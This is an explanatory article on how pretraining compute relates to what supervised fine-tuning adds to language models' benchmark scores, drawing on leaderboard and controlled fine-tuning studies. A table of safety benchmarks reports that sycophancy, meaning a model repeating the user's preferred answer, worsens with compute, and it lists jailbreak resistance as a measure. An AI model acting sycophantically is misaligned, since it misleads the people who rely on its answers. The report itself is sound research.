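# Why pretraining compute predicts how much supervised fine-tuning can improve a language model's benchmark scores

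## Pretraining compute, fine-tuning and what counts as an improvement

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Later stages adapt the model to how people will use it. The most common of these is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. SFT raises scores a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. One explanation is that pretraining determines much of what a model can do, so the amount of computation used in pretraining predicts what fine-tuning can achieve.

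Most pretraining text comes from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85.3% of the three trillion tokens in Dolma, an openly documented collection, come from the web archive Common Crawl. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text a model processes and generates. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers used to calculate a probability for each possible next token from the preceding text.

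Researchers call the model at the end of pretraining a base model. It continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an example. The base model GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story requests. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned and then trained on human feedback, began the story.

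Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Besides SFT, it includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. SFT examples may be instruction data, which pair a request with a good answer, or reasoning traces, which write out the steps to an answer and usually come from a stronger model. Researchers measure the effect of post-training with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of grade-school math word problems.

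### What each stage costs

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the factor of 6 from the work done on a single token. Running the model forward to get a prediction uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations. Working backward to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4N.

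The estimate is rough, partly because it omits some of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) points out that the omitted part is proportionally largest in small models. Researchers also count N differently. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, while the later Chinchilla study included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference.

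For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the same figure for a Llama model of that size. Its table lists 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for Qwen3-8B, which has as many parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so parameter count alone does not determine training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

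Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 600 million tokens. This takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁸), or about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is 0.004% of the pretraining compute. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in eight hours and the pretraining in nearly 23 years.

The gap is similar in real runs. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (the work of a one-petaflop/s machine in 4.9 days), about 0.13% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. For models with 7 billion parameters, *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023) estimates that fine-tuning takes between 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, depending on the dataset.

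Fine-tuning can have a large effect even when it uses a small share of the compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures an improvement by its "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it. On three benchmarks, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 with 175 billion, so its compute-equivalent gain was more than 130-fold. On other language datasets, InstructGPT improved little or not at all.

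### Level and gain

Two quantities are easy to confuse here. The level is the score a model reaches after fine-tuning. The gain is that score minus the base model's own score. In this invented example, two base models go through identical fine-tuning:

| Base model | Score before | Score after (level) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2 × 10²² FLOPs | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Larger, 7 × 10²³ FLOPs | 70% | 82% | 12 points |

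The larger model scores higher after fine-tuning but improves less, so "compute predicts the result of fine-tuning" could mean that more compute goes with a higher final score or with a smaller gain, and both are true. A correlation between compute and final score is also weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, because it would appear even if fine-tuning did nothing and each model kept its old score.

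The score ceiling accounts for part of the difference, because the larger model could gain at most 30 points and the smaller one could gain up to 70. Fine-tuning removed 40% of the larger model's errors and 36% of the smaller model's, so the larger model improved more by this measure, even though it gained fewer points.

Chance has a similar effect on low scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a score of 25%, so two base models that both score 25% may differ considerably in ability. A base model that rambles and never names an option can score below chance, and fine-tuning that only teaches it to reply with a letter will then raise its score by up to 25 points, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

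### Where to start counting

The gain also depends on how researchers test the base model. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the question. Few-shot testing adds a few solved examples, which show the model what to do without changing its parameters. If these examples raise the smaller model's score in the table from 30% to 48% and the larger model's from 70% to 72%, the gains from fine-tuning shrink to 7 and 10 points. The larger model now improves more, even though the fine-tuned scores are unchanged.

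Real models show swings of this size. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each GSM8K problem. A Llama base model with 3 billion parameters solved 56.71% of the problems zero-shot and 73.92% few-shot. The instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 32.67 points below its base model zero-shot, but only 3.9 points below it with eight solved examples. Part of these gaps may come from the sampling method, which deliberately varied the first token for base models but was ordinary random sampling for tuned models. The grading software also mattered. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one tuned model scored 10.8 points below its base model under one grader and 0.8 points below it under another.

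The prompt template around a question can determine whether a base model answers it at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) therefore sorted base models' responses into answers and mere continuations of the text, and used the result to pick the most suitable template for each model. Less careful testing makes training look more effective than it is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported starting scores well below the official or standardised ones. Quite a few of the trained models scored lower than their starting models did when those starting models were tested properly.

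The most detailed measurements of this problem concern chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. This involves no fine-tuning, but the gain is likewise calculated by subtracting a baseline score. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two baselines. For the first, they asked the model for only the final answer. For the second, they began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. Many models reasoned at length even when asked for only the answer, so the first baseline already included some of the benefit of reasoning. One commercial model gained 2.7 points over the first baseline and 16.0 over the second. Across 29 open models, switching baselines reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. On GSM8K, stronger models gained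 less than weaker ones over the first baseline but more over the second.

Ariel and colleagues measured the gain and the baseline score on different prompts, a precaution that studies of fine-tuning also need. When both come from the same test, a baseline that is low by chance inflates the gain, so weak models seem to improve more than they do.

### Counting repeated attempts

A language model normally samples each token from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a 64% chance of solving it within 20 attempts and a 99% chance within 100.

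To estimate the measure, researchers sample n ≥ k answers and count the correct ones, c. The chance that k of these answers, picked without replacement, are all wrong is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Subtracting this from 1 gives an unbiased estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average.

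The choice of k in pass@k can make a gain nearly vanish. Suppose fine-tuning raises the success rate on every problem from 5% to 60%. The gain is 55 points at pass@1, 36 points at pass@20 and less than one point at pass@100. The tuned model is far more reliable, but the base model could solve almost all the same problems given enough attempts. The measure works only where lucky guesses are rare. On a four-option test, for example, blind guessing reaches 99.7% at pass@20.

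### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made prominent the idea that pretraining supplies a model's abilities and fine-tuning brings them out. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

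The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples: 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 200 that they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing dataset. They trained on these examples, about 750,000 tokens in total, for 15 epochs, which took about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs by the 6ND formula. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated the model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to the responses of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

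The experiment supports the claim about format better than the claim about capabilities, because the workers judged which response they preferred and the experiment didn't include a benchmark to test whether answers were right. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) showed how much preference and correctness can differ. It fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The LIMA model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the GSM8K model scored 46.5%, yet an AI judge preferred the LIMA model's responses 84.4% of the time. The GSM8K model had an advantage on the benchmark because it had trained on the same kind of problems.

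Nathan Lambert defends a looser version in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, which describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". Lambert compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains most of its speed from aerodynamics and other adjustments. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. Lambert counts the last, high-quality portion of pretraining data as post-training, which makes the account easier to defend. Lambert thinks LIMA had the right intuition for the wrong reasons, because changes to how a model reasons are not superficial.

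*Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation (Yang, 2026), makes the strongest claim, that no amount of post-training can bring out "a capability that was never acquired during pretraining". The evidence is a fine-tuning run on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. About half of the answers in the training data were wrong, so the model can hardly have improved by memorising correct ones. But the run started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training, and some of the ability may come from that earlier post-training. One quick success also cannot establish a limit on all possible post-training.

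Some of the dispute is about definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and they offer a formal version of the hypothesis based on the length of computer programs.

### Elicitation and acquisition

Elicitation makes a model use an ability it already has, while acquisition gives it a new ability or fact. For example, when OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it answered about half the time and otherwise produced other text, such as a set of multiple-choice options. Training it to answer every time is elicitation, because it could already answer the question.

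Harder cases need a definition of what a model "already has". A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so strictly speaking it can already produce every correct answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore consider what a model can produce within a practical budget of sampling and search, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviours inside that set more frequent, while creation, their word for acquisition, enlarges the set. Either can raise a score, and knowing the training method isn't enough to tell which took place, since SFT on a stronger model's solutions may pass on behaviour that the base model would never have produced.

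Researchers have used pass@k with a large k to look for the boundary, mostly in studies of reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that all the reasoning paths of the trained models were already present in their base models. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that pass@256 rose along with pass@1 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, using a method that adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the boundary. This is evidence against a fixed limit, but it isn't decisive, because a base model that fails 256 times in a row may still succeed up to about 1% of the time, and training could have amplified that rate.

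Different evidence would count against each version of the hypothesis. LIMA's version is less plausible if accuracy keeps rising after the model has learned the format. Raghavendra and colleagues found this pattern, with formatting errors levelling off after about 100 examples while reasoning errors kept falling. Their result is compatible with Lambert's version, because longer fine-tuning might still be drawing out latent abilities. Lambert also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and claims only that eliciting existing ones is far more efficient. Large gains from modest amounts of data would count against that claim if they came on tasks where the base model shows no sign of ability, even when sampled many times.

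Yang's sentence is close to true by definition, since nobody can draw out what is not there. The substantive claim is that pretraining limits whatever post-training can achieve. That claim would be refuted if fine-tuning taught a model even one fact or skill known to be missing from its pretraining data, and the model then applied it to new questions.

None of these statements is about compute. Saying that pretraining compute predicts the limit, and not just that pretraining sets it, assumes that the number of operations is a good proxy for what the model has learned. The formula 6ND gives the same result for two models of the same size if one is trained on a trillion tokens of mathematics and the other on a trillion tokens of gossip. The assumption would fail if base models with equal compute scored very differently after identical fine-tuning, or if fine-tuning regularly raised a small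 model's scores to those of a model with a hundred times its compute. This would be true even if everything a model can do came from pretraining.

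## What leaderboards show about compute and scores after post-training

Public leaderboards are the broadest record of what post-training achieves at different levels of pretraining compute, because thousands of people have fine-tuned the same few dozen base models and submitted the resulting models. The largest is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025 and which tested every model with the same questions, prompts and software. This uniformity matters because, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* showed, different implementations of the same benchmark gave widely different scores and even changed the ranking of models.

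### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. A family is a set of models, such as Llama 2, that one developer trained at several sizes in much the same way. The researchers used principal component analysis, which condenses correlated scores into a few weighted sums called components. The first component, the one that varies most from model to model, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

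Within each family, this component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed. Ten times more compute raised the component by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family, 0.17 in Pythia and 0.13 in OPT. Compute therefore ranks models well within a family but poorly across families, so Ruan and colleagues used the components instead to predict other scores. They called the resulting formulas observational scaling laws, fitted them to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The formulas predicted the stronger models' scores more accurately than compute did.

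Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores from ordinary few-shot prompting and another to scores from chain-of-thought prompting. According to these curves, chain-of-thought prompting raises the score from 7% to 19% for a model as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, and from 18% to 64% for the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOPs. The more capable model gains far more from chain-of-thought prompting, but they left fine-tuning to future work.

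Later work questions what the components represent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that Ruan and colleagues set a model's capabilities equal to its first three components. These components summarize test scores, so they could reflect a shared test format as well as a shared ability. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that some such methods assume capabilities are independent, when they may depend on each other in complicated ways.

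### Estimating the attainable boundary

The most direct study of post-trained models is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It examines what score a developer can expect after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain the base model. The study combines about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. Each data point pairs a post-trained model's score with the pretraining compute of its base model, so all fine-tunes of one base model share the same compute figure.

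The researchers estimated an attainable boundary, the score that 98% of post-trained models at a given level of compute do not exceed. They preferred this to the highest score because the expected maximum rises with the number of attempts, even if nobody gets better at fine-tuning, and because a single outlier can determine it. For example, a fine-tune of Llama-3.2-1B named "Benchmaxx" scored 83% on one benchmark, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%.

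The method, quantile regression, is easiest to follow for models that all have the same compute. For a trial boundary q, a model that scores above q gets a penalty of 0.98 times its distance from q, and a model that scores below q gets a penalty of 0.02 times its distance. The best q has the lowest total penalty.

This rule puts q at the 98th percentile. Suppose five of 100 models lie above q. Raising q by a small amount ε reduces the penalty for those five by 5 × 0.98ε = 4.9ε and increases it for the other 95 by 95 × 0.02ε = 1.9ε, so the total penalty falls. When only two models remain above q, the decrease and the increase are both 1.96ε, and the total penalty is at its minimum.

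To cover all levels of compute at once, Zhang and colleagues replaced the single number q with a curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts flat, climbs and levels off. The researchers chose the values of y₀, L, a and β that minimize a slightly smoothed version of the penalty, summed across all models. They required β to be zero or positive so that the curve never falls as compute rises.

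The boundaries below are for 10²⁴ FLOPs, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens. The guessing scores are averages based on the number of answer options listed in Hugging Face's documentation.

| Benchmark | Task | Boundary | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as including a keyword | 82.8% | none |
| BBH | Varied reasoning and language tasks | 70.0% | about 29% |
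| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional questions with ten options | 56.3% | 10% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 53.9% | none |
| MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | 53.5% | about 34% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | 25% |

The GPQA boundary is only 17 points above guessing, so a model scoring near the top for this compute still had most of the possible improvement over guessing left to make.

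### Testing the boundary on later models

A curve with four adjustable values can fit past data but fail to predict new data. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others each lasting three months. They fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. If the curve predicts well, about 98% of the new models should score at or below it. The coverage error is the difference between the actual share and 98%.

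On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the coverage error stayed within two percentage points. This is a loose standard. An error of minus two points means that 4% of new models beat the boundary, twice the intended share. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the error can't exceed plus two points, and even a curve set far too high would pass. The average penalty is a better measure because it grows when the curve is too high. On new models, averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's penalty was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute. Compute therefore clearly helps to predict the boundary, but the improvement is moderate.

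The test was also easier than forecasting for entirely new models. Llama-3-8B alone was the base for 167, 113, 156 and 197 models in the four periods, so each curve was partly tested on more fine-tunes of a base model it already covered.

The newly evaluated models extend the test to March 2026 and include new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Nearly all of their scores still fell below the leaderboard curves, except on MATH Level 5, where the boundary had moved up, mainly at high compute.

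The relationship can fail, as it did on an older version of the leaderboard. By the third of the four periods that Zhang and colleagues defined, more compute brought little or no increase in the boundary on any benchmark except MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company replaced that version because the tests had become too easy and some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Compute can predict a boundary only while scores on a test can still rise and its content stays out of the training data.

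### MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5

The boundary describes the scores that models reach. To estimate how much post-training adds, Zhang and colleagues compared official base models with the boundary and subtracted each base model's score from that of its best post-trained version. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Gains on BBH, GPQA and MuSR were small, like those on MMLU-Pro, and this pattern held across the whole range of compute. How much post-training could add therefore depended more on the benchmark than on pretraining compute.

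The small gain on MMLU-Pro is stronger evidence than the large gain on MATH, because choosing the best of many post-trained versions exaggerates any gain, and fine-tuning still added little on MMLU-Pro. An ordinary fine-tune may score lower than its base model. For example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.9 on GPQA, compared with 19.7 for its base model. Both scores use Hugging Face's scale, where random guessing gets zero. Hugging Face also saw chat versions lose points on MATH because they had become too wordy.

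Part of the contrast, though, comes from how the leaderboard ran the tests. For MMLU-Pro, it gave the model five solved examples and compared its probabilities for the ten options. The examples help base models, while tuned models get no chance to write out their reasoning. On MATH, the model had to write a solution and finish in a specific format. IFEval included no examples, and Hugging Face acknowledges that the test's format favours chat models. Fine-tuning could therefore raise scores on MATH and IFEval through better formatting and written reasoning, which could not earn points on MMLU-Pro.

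Models score much higher on MMLU-Pro when they can write out their reasoning before answering. According to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, this raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points, compared with 1.5 points on the original MMLU. In September 2026, Hugging Face's *HF Hub Benchmark Dashboard* listed an open model with 36 billion parameters at 88% on MMLU-Pro, far above the leaderboard boundaries. Some of that difference probably comes from written reasoning and some from better models. The leaderboard's result is best read as showing only that post-training did little to improve the answers models choose without working through the question.

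Changes over time bring out the contrast again. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues let the boundary depend on parameter count and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, they estimated these values at the earliest and latest dates in the data:

| Benchmark | Earliest boundary | Latest boundary |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

The latest MATH figure is much higher than the 53.9% boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs because that boundary pools models from different dates. The researchers conclude that scale still limits knowledge, while small models can come close to the top scores in mathematics.

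The analysis holds parameters constant but lets compute and post-training vary, which weakens that conclusion. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs on two trillion tokens and 1.4 × 10²⁴ on 18 trillion, so longer pretraining could account for part of the rise on both benchmarks. Changes in post-training also contributed to the rise, particularly in mathematics.

The ceiling also hides some of the advantage of larger models. The analysis measures the effect of size in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. By this measure, size mattered more on MATH at the latest dates (a coefficient of 0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47), but the MATH boundary had little room to rise. If the coefficients refer to natural logarithms, doubling the parameters would raise the boundary from 94% to 96% on MATH and from 52% to 60% on MMLU-Pro.

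On MuSR, unlike the other two benchmarks, larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but larger post-trained models did, so the gain from post-training grew with model size. Base models' scores may not show a difference that appears after post-training. This would be expected if base models fail the test for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Scores that do not rise with compute

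Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the six benchmarks. The first three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first had a boundary that clearly rose with compute, while the other two boundaries were almost flat. Pretraining compute correlates with a model's general strength across the tests much more than with differences in what models of similar overall strength are good at.

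Results from safety tests are consistent with this. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. They gave each model a capability score, the first principal component of its results on ordinary benchmarks, and correlated it with the model's safety scores. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of their 26 chat models. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. In these results, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

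| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
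| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

GPQA, which some researchers use to study the supervision of advanced AI, had a correlation of 0.77 with compute. The tests on which compute best predicts scores, whether they rise or fall, mostly measure what a model knows. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) depends on training that developers choose to apply, and compute predicted it poorly. Sycophancy is an exception because it concerns behaviour but still worsened with compute. Its correlation with capability was almost the same in base models, at −0.66, so post-training alone can't explain the trend.

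With 21 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.43 could easily arise by chance, so the data can't distinguish a weak relationship from none for Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, GCG or MACHIAVELLI.

### How much of the variation compute explains

An upper boundary on scores can follow compute closely even if individual models' scores don't. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 individual models, mostly from the same leaderboard, using a regression that predicts the log-odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro from compute, release period and developer.

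Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a score corrected for guessing from 30% to about 49%. The researchers measured each factor's contribution as the average improvement in fit from adding it, across every possible order of adding the factors. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation between models, the developer for 14%, and the release period for less. The remaining 47% was unexplained.

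Some of that remainder must come from post-training, because fine-tunes of the same base model have nearly the same compute and often the same developer category and release period. After adjusting for developer and release period, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5 the ratio was 186, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that post-training matters more in mathematics, though the two studies used different statistics.

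Compute explains much more of the difference in scores when models differ enormously in compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring models in the first and last periods, compute rose about 5,000-fold and the corrected MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. The regression attributes more than the whole improvement to compute, partly offset by a loss from model-specific factors. That calculation relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. The researchers also excluded reasoning models, and including them would have weakened the relationship at the top.

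*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) presents a scaling law that accounts for the difference between base and tuned models. The law assumes that a few underlying skills determine scores on 12 leaderboard benchmarks. Each model family has its own starting level for each skill, but as parameters and training tokens increase, all families improve at the same rate. The researchers treated the instruction-tuned versions of a family as a separate family.

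This choice assumes that tuned and base models start at different levels but improve at the same rate, so tuning adds the same amount of skill to a small model as to a large one. Compute would then predict the level of skill after tuning but not the gain in skill. The gain in benchmark points would still vary, because the same increase in skill yields more points in the middle of an S-shaped curve than at either end. The law predicted larger models' scores about as well as competing formulas, or better, but a good overall fit doesn't show that tuning has a constant effect.

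### What a leaderboard cannot separate

None of these studies isolates supervised fine-tuning. Leaderboard models have gone through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, merging with other models and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Hugging Face found highly ranked entries produced by more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging. The boundary shows the scores that the best of these combinations achieved, so supervised fine-tuning alone may achieve less. Distillation also makes a small model's score appear to have taken less compute than it did, because the formula 6ND does not count the compute used to train the stronger model.

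Some base models have far more fine-tunes than others. In the four leaderboard periods, Zhang and colleagues list 633 models built on Llama-3-8B and 26 built on Llama-3-70B. A percentile, unlike a maximum, does not automatically rise with the number of attempts, but it depends on which base models people choose. Suppose two base models had equal compute, and fine-tunes of the stronger one score 50% while those of the weaker one score 40%. The 98th percentile is 40% if one fine-tune in 100 is built on the stronger model, but 50% if half are, although neither base model has changed. Popularity can also improve the fine-tunes, since people copy and refine each other's methods.

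There are thousands of scores, but only 26 base models appear at least ten times in any one period, so the shape of the curve depends on about two dozen levels of compute. Another thousand fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B would improve the estimate of the boundary at that model's level of compute, but wouldn't show how the boundary changes with compute.

This affects one of Zhang and colleagues' main claims, that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than it predicts a base model's score. They show that base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less, while the upper scores of post-trained models rose more steadily. But each base score comes from a single model, while each upper score summarizes many. Suppose that a larger model is truly two points better than a smaller one, and that each single score has a random error of about three points. The larger model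 will then score lower 32% of the time. If pooling many models cuts the error to one point, this happens only 8% of the time, so the steadier rise could come from pooling alone. The fitted sigmoid can't rule this out, because it can't fall as compute increases. A fairer comparison would use one fine-tuned version of each base model.

Developers who can afford large training runs can usually also afford better data and more skilled staff, and later base models generally benefited from both. Mertens and colleagues estimate that by 2024–2025, shared technical progress let developers reach the same MMLU-Pro score with 7.5 times less compute than in 2022–2023.

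Differences between developers were larger still. By the same regression, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft's Phi models were trained partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. The models may have learned more per token from this data, or the data may have resembled the benchmark questions more closely. Fine-tuning Phi and competing models in the same way before testing them would help distinguish these explanations.

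## What happens when every base model gets the same fine-tuning

A leaderboard compares models that different people have fine-tuned in different ways. Researchers can remove that difference by fine-tuning many base models on the same examples before testing them. If models with equal pretraining compute reach similar scores after this fine-tuning, compute is a good proxy for what a base model contributes to its fine-tuned score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, fine-tuned and tested 56 base models this way, with sizes from 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

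Newer models may have outscored older ones at equal compute because of training on the test task, which means training on data that resembles a benchmark's kind of task. This differs from contamination, where the test questions themselves leak into the training data, and it is legitimate and common. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data partly by comparing benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which trains a classifier to recognise documents that resemble benchmark examples and then keeps only the top 10% of the text.

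### The 56-model experiment

Of the 56 models, 34 date from before November 2023. The researchers chose that cutoff because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. They fine-tuned each model separately for two benchmarks. For MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge, they used about 100,000 questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples (200 million tokens). They trained each model for three passes through each dataset.

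To compare newer and older models at equal compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this formula:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, 25% on MMLU.
- c_e is the point of emergence, the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing.
- α is the slope, the accuracy gained per unit of log compute beyond that point.
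- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.
- ε is random variation.

Suppose that scores on a four-option test stay at the 25% expected from guessing until 10²² FLOPs, that each tenfold increase in compute then adds 20 points, and that θ is 7 points. An older model trained with 10²³ FLOPs would score 25 + 20 = 45%, and a newer model trained with the same compute would score 45 + 7 = 52%.

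Before fine-tuning, the newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. After identical fine-tuning, the difference was about half a point on each, too small to distinguish from zero. The result held when the researchers moved the cutoff date between older and newer models by two months in either direction. Models pretrained on both English and Chinese also led mainly English ones before fine-tuning, by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead disappeared after fine-tuning.

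Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, scored lower than they had before when fine-tuned at the standard learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. The researchers fine-tuned these models at a tenth of that rate. As a check, they picked the best of five rates for every newer model and left the older models' rates unchanged. Even with this advantage, the newer models led by only half a point on MMLU.

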